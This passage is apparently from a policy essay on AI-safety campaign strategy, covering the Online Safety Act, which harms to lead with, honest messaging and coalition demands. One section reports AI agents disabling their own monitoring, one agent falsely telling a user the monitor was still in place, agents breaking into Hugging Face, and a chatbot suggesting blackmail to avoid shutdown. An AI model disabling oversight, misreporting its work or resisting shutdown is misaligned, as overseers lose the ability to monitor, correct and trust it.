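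The Act has also begun to apply to AI. In late 2024 Ofcom wrote to online services to explain when the Act applied to chatbots, after an American teenager died and users made chatbots that imitated two dead British girls, one of them Molly Russell (Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act*). Standalone chatbots still fell largely outside the Act, because it was written for search engines and services where users see each other's posts. In February 2026, after Ofcom had opened an investigation into a chatbot that people used to make sexualised images, the government promised to close this gap by applying the duties on illegal content to chatbot providers (Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks*, 2026). Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes further changes that make creating fake intimate images, including AI-generated ones, a priority offence.

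All of these additions concern what people see online or do to each other through an online service. So does Ofcom's October 2026 proposal, described in Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, to add posts about depression and body-shaming posts to the material that platforms must keep from children. A law against extinction risk would have to control what a company trains in its own data centres, possibly before the public has used the system. The Act has widened a great deal but has not extended to this different kind of risk, because it works by listing offences and kinds of content, and losing control of an AI is neither.

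The Online Safety Act could still become a step towards regulating extinction risk. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) describes amendments to two unrelated bills that would let ministers expand the Act's rules by as much as a third, while Parliament could only accept or reject each change as a whole. A minister who wanted to regulate the training of powerful AI might find these powers useful, but the government has no reason to use them for that, since it has called a bill to prohibit superintelligence the wrong approach. When Alex Sobel and other Members of Parliament wanted to act on catastrophic risk in 2026, they chose a cybersecurity bill and then a separate bill on superintelligence, rather than trying to extend the Online Safety Act.

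California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic AI risks, did not grow out of the law on companion chatbots that the legislature passed the same year. SB 53 requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It followed a bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, so its supporters had asked for action on catastrophe directly, lost, and then won a milder law. California's privacy law, another example people often cite, did expand, and some 20 states copied it, but it is still about privacy.

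The case for widening is stronger if it rests on what regulators learn to do. The Online Safety Act gave Ofcom experience of making companies assess risks, demanding their records and enforcing rules against them, and a regulator of advanced AI would need to do all of this too. But Ofcom is already busy. Griffiths, who runs its online safety work, writes that it is enforcing the Act, bringing the remaining parts into force and preparing for many new government measures, all at once. A new agency with a few dozen specialists might be better at supervising a handful of AI companies.

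Public support for child safety has also helped the Act to survive. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament debated and rejected the idea. Support for child safety might also protect a future section on catastrophic AI risk, but only if the Act had to be kept or repealed as a whole. A government could easily keep the protections for children and drop the section that AI companies disliked most.

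Starting with familiar harms also takes time, which is a problem for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Six years passed between Molly Russell's death and the Online Safety Act, and Ofcom was still putting parts of the Act into effect three years later. A campaigner who starts with the harm chatbots do to children would have to wait for a first law, and then for that law to be widened to cover extinction risk. If superintelligence is as near as the campaigner thinks, the wider law might come too late.

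### Testing whether a harm makes a good on-ramp

Campaigners who can't rely on people changing their minds or on laws being broadened can choose a harm that makes both less necessary. A harm is more useful for this if it shares a cause or a remedy with extinction risk. Learning about a harm with the same cause teaches people something they need to understand the argument about extinction. If the remedy is the same, even people who never come to fear extinction are campaigning for something that would reduce the risk.

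The second answer depends on the campaign's demand. The table assumes that the campaign wants governments to prohibit superintelligence.

| Harm | Same cause as extinction risk? | Same remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that weaken their own monitoring | Yes. Developers cannot reliably predict what a trained system will do. | Partly. Better monitoring might be enough to fix the cases known so far. |
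| Concentration of power | Mostly. A few companies are racing to build superintelligence. | Partly. Some ways of spreading power would make the race harder to stop. |
| Job loss | Partly. Companies want AI that can do all human work, but some layoffs have other causes. | Only if people ask for AI to slow down. Retraining does not reduce extinction risk. |
| Data centre water use | Barely. Both involve large data centres, but the danger does not come from the water. | No. A data centre that used no water could train the same system. |

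The agents come from two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, described in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. On 3 October, an agent that was making a repair switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the workplace chat, and it treated this as a reason to stop the alerts too. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that another agent, which was moving a program, had removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that the monitor was still in place.

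Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had seen several other agents launch software with the monitoring switched off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

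These incidents pass the first half of the test easily. The argument for extinction risk depends on developers being unable to ensure that a system does what they intended, and here a leading developer could not explain why its own agents had disabled their monitoring. To get from the incident to extinction risk, someone who understands it only has to imagine the same thing happening in a system that people could not overrule. Campaigners don't have to exaggerate either. As far as anybody knows, the agents were overdoing ordinary instructions, so describing them as plotting to escape would go beyond the evidence.

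The incidents make a less certain case for a prohibition. OpenAI responded by making its monitoring harder to disable and by developing tests for whether models tend to evade it. A listener might reasonably conclude that the company had found a fault and was repairing it. A campaigner for a prohibition therefore has to argue that such repairs will not keep up with more capable systems. Compulsory audits or incident reports would be easier to campaign for, because the disclosures directly show what such rules are for. The incidents also had no victim, so they might be less effective with the public than a story about a harmed child, although no published test of messages has included them.

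Concentration of power and extinction risk have similar causes. A company that built superintelligence might gain power over everybody else if it kept control of it, and might get everybody killed if it lost control. People who fear either outcome have a reason to stop the race to build it, but they may disagree about measures short of that. Someone who mainly fears monopoly might want governments to break up the largest companies or make them release their models for anyone to use, which would leave more developers to supervise. Someone who mainly fears extinction might accept a single, closely guarded international project, which the first person would strongly oppose.

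Job loss is more closely connected to extinction risk than it seems, because AI that could replace every worker could also replace AI researchers, and might then improve itself faster than people could follow. A campaigner can explain this in a few sentences to someone already worried about their job. But many current layoffs have little to do with AI. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng complains that businesses that overhired during the pandemic now blame AI for their layoffs. The usual remedies for job loss, such as retraining and unemployment benefits, would also leave AI development unchanged. Job loss is therefore a good starting point for a campaign to slow AI down, provided the campaign makes that demand from the beginning.

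Data centre water use does worst on this test, even though environmental harm came first in the British trial of what moves people to act. Marchers in London often mentioned data centres and water, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. A company could satisfy them by cooling its machines differently or building somewhere wetter, and still train the same system. Ng also argues that people greatly overestimate the environmental harm from data centres. If he is right, some of these supporters will leave when they learn the facts, and they may trust the campaigner less on other subjects.

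Residents who object to a data centre often ask for a moratorium on building, which is closer to what a campaigner on extinction risk wants. A moratorium in one town probably just moves the data centre to another, but if enough places refused, companies would have less computing power and might progress more slowly. The moratoriums would have this benefit even if the residents learned nothing about AI. A campaigner who supports moratoriums for this reason is allying with residents on one demand and should not count on them joining the campaign against extinction risk.

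### Whether it is honest to lead with something else

Starting with familiar harms also raises a moral objection, which Nate Soares has turned into practical advice. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urges people to name the problem that really worries them. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern anyone raised was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might start wiping out humanity in as little as three years.

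In the discussion below the essay, Soares argues that a concern chosen because it seems more palatable is often no more palatable than the real one. He adds that talking about it uses up time, confuses people who are trying to understand the situation, makes listeners suspect that something is being hidden, and can drive away allies who disagree about the smaller issue. Only the point about suspicion has much to do with honesty. The others are about effectiveness, and a campaigner could test them.

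Soares's main example is SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised the people drafting it to say much more plainly that AI threatened extinction. He thinks politicians saw a bill that asked mainly for annual safety reports and concluded that it was meant to protect established companies from competition. If its supporters really thought everyone might die, he writes, asking for annual reports would "practically be fishy". A friend who had helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

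One of his critics in the discussion asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares answered that he remembered expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he said hindsight might be affecting his memory. That is a much weaker claim than saying that honesty wins votes, and a campaigner who needs a law this year might not accept that tradeoff.

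Soares's better evidence comes from seeking endorsements for his book with Yudkowsky, in which they do not soften their message. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and famous people rarely answered emails sent without an introduction. Praising a book is also easier than voting for a law. The endorsements show that some serious people will publicly support a blunt warning, which many campaigners had doubted, but not that most people will.

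The honesty objection applies to fewer campaigners than it might seem to. Someone who is sincerely worried about both jobs and extinction isn't hiding anything by starting with jobs, as long as they don't deny the other worry. Soares is happy to tell a senator what he believes and then work with them wherever their interests overlap. He objects to people who think superintelligence is the pressing danger but talk only about terrorists making bioweapons. A campaigner can start with a familiar harm and still meet his objection by saying early on that they have a larger fear. Some listeners will leave when they hear this, but they would probably have been angrier to find out later.

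Ng makes a related charge from the other side of the debate. He deeply disagrees that AI will cause extinction but respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear it. He is troubled by organisations that are "surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cites a large British study in which messages about AI warfare and environmental damage did better than messages about extinction, and he predicts a flood of messages on those subjects. He says that when he hears an argument against AI, he considers whether the speaker has a consistent position or is promoting whatever seems likely to sway people at the time.

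Ng wants AI to develop faster and supports a White House proposal to override state laws that limit its development, so he benefits if people distrust these campaigns. It is also honest to test which of several true statements persuades people most, as charities do before asking for donations. But his suspicion is reasonable when a group that had cared only about extinction starts talking about AI's water use shortly after a survey shows that the issue is popular. Researchers publish these surveys, so opponents can read them, and some already claim that public support for AI safety is manufactured.

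A group can ask itself whether it would keep working on a harm if polls showed that the public cared less about it, as a children's charity would. ControlAI passes this test for extinction, which it has kept at the centre of its campaign although the public responds to it least. A group that took up data centres because they ranked high with the public, and would drop them if they fell in the next ranking, is doing what Ng describes.

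The honesty of a message is harder to judge when one person pays for it and another delivers it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how groups that fear extinction fund people who make online videos. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 such projects, and its application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on the condition that 60% of what they made was about AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Some of the funded videos leave out the direst forecasts and discuss how fast AI is improving or how existing systems have behaved unexpectedly.

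Many of the creators are not hiding their own beliefs. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, posts about AI mainly in connection with jobs, for an audience that might not otherwise hear from people in AI safety. Hank Green, who made a paid video with ControlAI for his science channel, leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", so it would be dishonest for him to say otherwise. The organisation paying for the video is the one worried about extinction, so viewers need to know who it is and what it wants. A video about jobs deceives nobody if the creator tells them this. Otherwise, viewers may feel tricked when they find out, even if every statement in the video was true.

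The money does buy attention. The videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million and Green's video 1.8 million. But the groups have published nothing on whether people who watch a video about automation go on to watch one about extinction. They could find out fairly easily by putting a link to the extinction video under the automation one and counting the clicks.

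Trying to get attention can also distort a message that is openly about danger. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel on AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a change he based on a detail deep in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views. Although the detail was real, the new title probably led viewers to expect something other than a laboratory test.

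Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic and founded a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. He introduces himself to strangers in bars, airports and taxis as an AI researcher and tells them, "I think we might all die". He says they are usually shocked and want to hear more. It is harder to leave a conversation in a taxi than to scroll past an advert, so we can't infer from this how an advert with the same words would do. His experience does suggest that campaigners who can talk to people in person have less need to start with familiar harms, and that they should try stating the extinction risk directly before assuming that nobody wants to hear about it.

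## Choosing one demand or a list of demands

Some people who dislike AI would rather campaign against all of it than against superintelligence alone. "Anti-AI" is a simple message, and it would let them oppose AI art and robotic weapons at the same time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a campaign to ban superintelligence should not require its supporters to agree on anything else. They leave aside whether AI art and other uses of AI are good or bad.

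### The argument against packaging

Their argument goes like this:

1. Superintelligence would kill everyone, so governments urgently need to ban it worldwide.
2. A worldwide ban needs the support of many countries, and of rival factions inside them, that agree on very little.
3. People who disagree about AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars or AI in schools all want humanity to survive, so any of them could support the ban.
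4. If supporters also have to take a particular side on AI art, people on the other side leave. A condition about drones then loses some of those who remain, and so on.
5. Restricting AI art would not make superintelligence any less deadly, so the campaign gets nothing in return for the people it has lost.
6. Campaigners should therefore demand the ban by itself and pursue their other causes separately.

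Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity". Their argument depends on the other demands leaving the risk of extinction unchanged, though they do not say this outright. Someone who thinks licences and audits would also reduce the risk has good reason to ask for those too.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider only the people who leave when a campaign adds a demand, but others may join because of it. A teachers' union that would never campaign about superintelligence alone might join if the campaign also had a demand about schools.

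Their precedent is the Cold War. East and West each thought the other a terrible threat, but both treated nuclear annihilation as a different kind of threat from ideological defeat. They set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperated on nonproliferation treaties while remaining enemies.

The Cold War shows that enemies can cooperate on survival without first settling their other disputes. The United States and China would have to do the same to ban superintelligence. But the Cold War is a weaker precedent for getting them to agree on the danger, because leaders on both sides knew what one bomb had done to Hiroshima and neither side expected to gain from a nuclear war. A government that doubts the extinction argument may expect to gain a great deal from superintelligence. The superpowers' agreements also let them keep thousands of warheads, whereas a ban would make the United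 States and China give up something they want.

Cold War negotiators also sometimes combined issues. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. In the Helsinki accords of 1975, the Soviet Union accepted language on human rights in a document that also declared Europe's postwar borders inviolable, which it badly wanted. In both cases a second demand probably helped bring in governments that had little interest in the first. But the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons supports Yudkowsky and Soares. The US Senate never ratified it, largely because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which was unrelated to missile numbers.

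### How many supporters a list costs

Suppose a campaign has five demands, 70% of people support each one, and support for each demand is independent of support for the others. If members have to back all five, about 17% of people (0.7⁵) qualify.

But many people who disagree with a demand do not mind it enough to leave. If each of five demands drives away only 5% of the remaining people, about 77% stay (0.95^5).

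| Number of demands | Members must support every demand (70% support each) | Members leave only over a strong objection (5% leave over each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 2 | 49% | 90% |
| 5 | 17% | 77% |
| 10 | 3% | 60% |
| 33 | less than 0.001% | 18% |

In reality, people who support one demand are more likely to support the others. Someone who wants AI companies to pay for the harm they cause probably also wants them to protect children. If the same 70% of people supported all five demands, 70% would qualify instead of 17%. If the opposition were spread over as many people as possible, everyone would oppose at least one demand, so nobody would qualify.

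When a poll reports support for each demand separately, the share of people who support all of them can fall within a wide range. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), reported on the declaration's website, 1,004 likely American voters chose between opposing statements about AI. The poll found that 80% preferred human control with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI, 72% wanted companies to be legally responsible for harms, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. If these opinions were independent, 29% of voters would hold all four. If they overlapped as much as possible, 69% would. The institute could find the actual share among respondents by counting those who gave all four answers, provided it asked everyone all four questions.

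The prohibition was the least popular of the four policies, so a campaign for a ban can count on 69% of voters at most. True support for all four may be lower than the poll found, because the institute wrote the questions and wants these policies. Probably few of the ban's supporters would leave if the campaign also asked for child protection, since few people who want to ban superintelligence are likely to object to protecting children from chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares chose harder examples, AI art and military drones, on which people who want a ban could easily disagree with each other.

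People's tolerance for demands they disagree with also depends on what the coalition asks them to do. A legislator has to accept or reject a five-part bill as a whole, and a government has to do the same with a treaty. Signing an open letter commits people to much less, and one signatory of the 2023 pause letter disagreed with nearly every line of it. A coalition that publishes letters and holds rallies is therefore closer to the 77% case, and one trying to pass a law is closer to the 17% case.

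Another difficulty with a treaty is that some members are indispensable. One of the Pro-Human AI Declaration's principles is that AI must not curtail freedom of speech or religious practice. Most Americans would be happy with that, but the Chinese government would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that contained it, and a ban without China would leave one of the main competitors free to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest here, because a clause that puts off only one government could ruin an international ban.

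### Trading support

Multiplying percentages also leaves out how much people care about each demand. Suppose a country has three groups of equal size. Parents want rules for chatbots, trade unionists want protection from dismissal, and the third group wants a ban on superintelligence. Each group values its own demand at 10 points and mildly dislikes the other two, which it values at −2 points each.

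Only a third of the country supports any one of these demands, but every group is better off with the full list than with nothing, because 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. If the groups agree to support each other, the whole country backs the list, whereas multiplying the thirds together would suggest that under 4% would. Political scientists call this kind of agreement logrolling, and legislators often do it.

A coalition may lose a group that gets what it wants before the others. If the government passes the chatbot rules, the two demands still on the list are worth −4 points to the parents, who no longer have a reason to campaign. A government that opposed a ban could break up the coalition with this small concession. Trading also works badly when other groups strongly dislike one of the demands. If the trade unionists thought a ban would destroy jobs, and disliked it by 9 points instead of 2, the list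 would be worth −1 to them and they would refuse to join. People who fear extinction are asking for something much more drastic than chatbot rules, so they may find it hard to get other groups to accept the trade.

### Three campaigns that chose differently

The Statement on Superintelligence, PauseAI US and the Pro-Human AI Declaration differ widely in how much they ask supporters to agree to. The total below for the Statement comes from the AI Safety Newsletter, and those for the declaration come from the Future of Life Institute, which organised both texts.

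| Campaign | Demand | What supporters accept | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | The demand, whatever their reasons | More than 50,000 people |
| PauseAI US | Pause the training of the most advanced AI | The demand, whatever their reasons | Volunteers who lobby Congress |
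| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles | The "spirit" of the principles | 908 individuals and 313 organisations |

The Statement's one sentence doesn't define superintelligence, specify who would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus, or mention enforcement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton all signed it. They could probably do so partly because it left these points open. The Future of Life Institute had more than 15,000 signatures by the evening of the day it published the text. The AI Safety Newsletter called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

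PauseAI US is organised on the same principle. It demands a pause in the training of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). Its founder, Holly Elmore, and most of the other leaders mainly fear extinction, but its members also include artists worried about copyright, actors who want control of their digital likenesses, climate activists, and diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries. Elmore argues that people don't know which of AI's possible harms will happen, and that a pause is one of the few remedies that would help with nearly all of them, so people who work on bias and people who fear extinction have no reason to compete.

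She is right that these people can support a pause without contradicting each other, but it would not help them all equally. The image generators that artists complain about and the tools for making deepfakes already exist. A pause would stop companies from training more powerful versions but leave the current ones in use. For people who fear extinction, a pause would prevent the harm they are worried about, at least while it lasted.

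PauseAI US is open about its leaders' main reason. When it invited volunteers to Washington in April 2026 to learn lobbying and meet congressional offices, it said the purpose was "to prevent AI from destroying the world". Someone can join because of copyright, but will probably learn the leaders' main concern quite soon.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration took much more negotiation. According to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), its supporters wrote it over several workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans. The text has 33 principles, one fewer than Dawn counted. They include labels on AI-generated content, tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts, and criminal penalties for some executives. One principle repeats the Statement's prohibition but would require scientists to agree only that superintelligence *can* be safe,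 rather than that it *will* be. A company might meet this weaker condition by showing that a safe method exists, even if nobody had to use it.

Signatories to the version that the Future of Life Institute published after the New Orleans meeting agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. Since nobody has to accept all 33, the length of the list should put off fewer people, but each signature is also less informative. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft signed, although in November 2025 he had announced a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". He could argue that his version would be controllable, but a lawmaker can't tell from his signature whether he supports the prohibition.

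The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American federation of trade unions, attached its own statement, which supported the spirit of the principles and added eight policies, including stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection. The statement does not mention superintelligence. It emphasises AI's limitations and the skills AI cannot replace, whereas people who fear extinction expect AI to surpass humans at almost everything. Both groups can sign the same list, but they would describe the problem to a senator quite differently.

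Members of the public see even less of the prohibition. Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), a petition that aims for a million signatures, presents five headings, including "Keep Humans in Charge" and "Protect the Human Experience". The prohibition on superintelligence appears only in the full text, which people have to follow a link to read. A million signatures would show support for human control of AI in general, but a campaigner could not honestly present them as a million votes for a ban.

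The declaration's 908 individual signatories can't be used to judge whether a list is less popular than a single demand, because the institute invites only organisations and prominent individuals to endorse the declaration itself, whereas anyone could sign the Statement. The 313 organisations that endorsed the declaration are a better indication of the support a list can attract. They include teachers' and actors' unions, Christian groups and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which must all justify their work to members or supporters. A union can more easily explain spending time on a list that mentions jobs than on a sentence about superintelligence.

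A broader list of demands may also move the work further from a ban. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute helped to found, has more than 50 member organisations and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its five areas of work are coordinating policy, designing better AI systems, working with countries other than the United States and China, testing messages, and creating demand for better products. A ban could come under policy coordination, but a member could do useful work in all five areas without asking for one.

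On 15 September 2026 the institute brought many of these allies together in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) said the aim was to get Congress to act faster. Several hundred people came, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Sanders talked about tens of millions of lost jobs, and called on President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon said Congress would take too long and wanted Trump to act by executive order. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips.

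This disagreement would have come up even if the assembly had made only one demand. Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence without having to decide whether to treat the Chinese government as a partner or an enemy, because the statement does not mention China. People who sign a short text can postpone such questions until somebody has to write a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that the Cold War powers negotiated while still regarding each other as enemies, but persuading Bannon of that could be harder than getting his signature was.

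Other speakers had different demands. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, wanted politicians to treat safety as no less important than innovation. Weingarten praised an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that protects students' data, which shows that one member of a coalition can get part of what it wants directly from a company. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children. She said parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Other members of a coalition might accept such an offer, which could split the coalition.

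Neither the assembly nor the other campaigns have yet won a pause or a prohibition. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the day after the assembly, Stan reports, but Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had already been in the news for days. Sanders and Greg Casar had announced their bill before the assembly. Curi thought it was far from clear whether such unusual alliances would lead to policy.

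The campaigns share many supporters. Bannon, Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the former national security adviser Susan Rice signed both the Statement and the declaration. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the Statement and spoke at the assembly. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the declaration, and some of its members belong to PauseAI US. Project Liberty, a nonprofit that wants people to control their own data, endorsed the declaration and helps run the Pro-Human AI Coalition.

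The choice between one demand and a list is less stark than Yudkowsky and Soares make it sound. Someone who rejects the declaration because of its principle against legal personhood for AI can still sign the Statement. An organiser who keeps a separate text for the ban loses no supporters by also publishing a list, although the two will compete for staff and press coverage.

Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* is another way to combine many concerns with a single demand. Popular video creators are collecting signatures for a global slowdown through international agreements, and the campaign leaves the reasons for signing open. The creators mention scams, deepfakes, artists who have to compete with copies of themselves, and the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, which left demands out of its 2023 extinction statement to avoid dividing the signatories,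 has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

### When the right policy changes

Keeping to one demand causes problems if that demand later turns out to be wrong. Anton Leicht argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that any popular movement for AI safety is likely to face this situation. Members judge a movement by its progress towards specific demands, so they can feel betrayed when leaders change one, and the movement may split. But nobody yet knows much about which AI policies will prove useful, and the answer changes with the technology. It depends, for example, on how good Chinese models are and on how much computing power companies use to run systems rather than train them.

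Leicht gives two examples of demands that would be unworkable by now: a pause at the level of GPT-4, and limits on training runs above 10^25 calculations. A limit of this kind goes out of date as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. For example, if the computation needed fell to a third each year, then after three years a system that once needed 10^25 calculations would need only about 4 × 10^23, and a law with the old limit would allow it.

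Leicht also compares AI safety with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union and with road safety. The Leave campaign did very well with one policy that people supported for many different reasons, but its leaders could not transfer that support to another issue after the referendum. Road safety campaigners could move more easily from seatbelts to car design to speed limits, because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. People cannot see the risk of extinction fall in the same way.

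A campaigner can avoid part of this problem by demanding a result and leaving the technical rules to specialists. A demand to ban superintelligence does not go out of date when training becomes more efficient, and a regulator could lower the limit on computation without the movement having to change its demand. The meaning of "frontier AI", the term in PauseAI US's demand, also changes as the technology advances, unlike that of "more powerful than GPT-4". In September 2025, Leicht wrote that AI safety had no policy goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union. The Statement on Superintelligence came out the following month.

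The British example also shows a risk of this solution. Voters chose to leave without choosing the terms, and Parliament then rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times in 2019, partly because people who had campaigned together disagreed about what leaving meant. Supporters of a ban could similarly disagree about where superintelligence begins, since some would want to stop AI systems that do AI research and others would think those systems harmless. The movement would need leaders its members trusted to settle such questions, but Leicht doubts that a popular movement would give its leaders that much freedom.

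A longer list would not solve the problem either. The declaration's principles are general enough to last for years, but for the same reason a legislator can't work out from them what to write into a bill. A campaign that chose 33 precise rules instead would have to keep all of them up to date.

Leicht would prefer separate organisations that each speak for one group on one issue, such as artists on copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. He thinks small groups like this are less likely to be captured or accused of having manufactured support. Like Yudkowsky, he wants to keep other issues apart from extinction. But groups working on copyright and child protection would not produce a ban on superintelligence, so his proposal suits people who think moderate laws can make AI safe enough and offers little to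 those who think only a ban will do.

### When supporters have different reasons

Some people who do want a halt have a different worry about accepting support for any reason. In an online discussion of coalition protests, one of them argued that substantially reducing the risk would take very drastic policies, such as a limit of eight AI chips per private owner or an international pause negotiated with China. Governments will adopt such policies only if the people involved have a fairly accurate picture of the danger. They have to understand what superintelligence is, why it would be hard to control, and that no company or country can safely slow down alone. Listeners often imagine a better chatbot instead, and talking about unrelated harms uses up time that campaigners need to correct this.

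The same person would feel differently if a politically feasible policy already existed and needed only more supporters. The objection is therefore specific to any-reason coalitions for drastic demands. Labels on AI-generated pictures work just as well if a shopkeeper who supports them has no theory of superintelligence. But misunderstandings about a global halt could be fatal. Someone who supports a halt because of job losses might see no harm in exempting a secret military laboratory that employs a few hundred people, while someone who fears extinction would think that laboratory could kill everyone.

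The Cold War comparison supports this objection. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, East and West cooperated after agreeing that nuclear war was a realistic and serious threat, so they acted on a shared concern rather than for separate reasons.

Elmore's organisation suggests an answer, which is that leaders need to understand more than members do. Most of PauseAI US's leaders fear extinction, so they would notice an exemption for military laboratories even if a member who joined over copyright did not. Likewise, the officials who draft and enforce a treaty have to understand why the exemption matters, but not everyone who signs a petition for the treaty needs to. A campaign can accept any supporter while carefully explaining extinction risk to the lawmakers who would write the rules, as ControlAI does in its briefings.

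This answer works better for passing a ban than for keeping one. A ban might have to last for decades, and over that time people would learn more about what advanced AI could have done for medicine or wages. Voters who had supported it because of deepfakes could reasonably change their minds once better labels had solved that problem. The Statement's two conditions give some protection, because the prohibition would stay until scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe, even if the public strongly supported building it. But a parliament can repeal any law, whether or not its conditions have been met. Campaigners who win a ban with the help of people who don't fear extinction would therefore still have to persuade many of them that the danger is real, before the benefits lost to the ban became a bigger political issue than the danger.

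## Organising joint campaigns with groups that have other concerns

A campaign can keep its own demand and still act alongside groups that want something else. Campaigns usually do this because people with very different worries about AI oppose the same few companies.

### One opponent, several reasons

In 2023 a researcher in solar geoengineering, which studies ways to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, argued that people who work on AI's present harms and people who fear extinction should both want slower research, less hype and more public scrutiny. The first group often regard chatbots as crude imitators of human text, while the second expect superintelligence. The researcher thought this disagreement mattered scientifically but not politically, because in either case a few companies are making decisions for everyone else. If the systems are crude, these companies are still using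 them in ways that hurt people who had no say, and talk of a marvellous future gives them an excuse. If superintelligence is near, the same companies are risking everyone's lives.

The researcher pointed out that much smaller coalitions had halted the development of geoengineering for at least a decade. That precedent is encouraging but weak, because nobody was making billions from solar geoengineering, whereas AI companies have paying customers and governments that want them to succeed.

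Groups that share an opponent may also want different remedies. The researcher suggested using copyright suits, competition law, liability and limits on computing power against the companies. Artists who win a copyright suit may get paid while the company goes on training larger systems. Limits on computing power would do more to reduce the risk of extinction, but might do nothing for the artists.

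In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* added the practical argument that people who fear extinction are too few to win alone. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, argued that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with larger constituencies. He expects Congress to write its AI laws around whichever organised groups turn up. He would start with the people AI has already hurt, because he thinks they will fight hardest.

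John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, mainly fears extinction but wants campaigners to "run full speed ahead" towards parents worried about their children and residents worried about data centres. Anton Leicht, a critic of mass AI safety movements, said that popular proposals, such as data centre moratoriums, are not necessarily good policy. He thinks AI safety's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

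Both could be right, because McCoy explains how to gain power and Leicht worries about how people would use it. The risk is also much lower when groups ally for one afternoon or one vote than when they form a permanent movement.

### The London march

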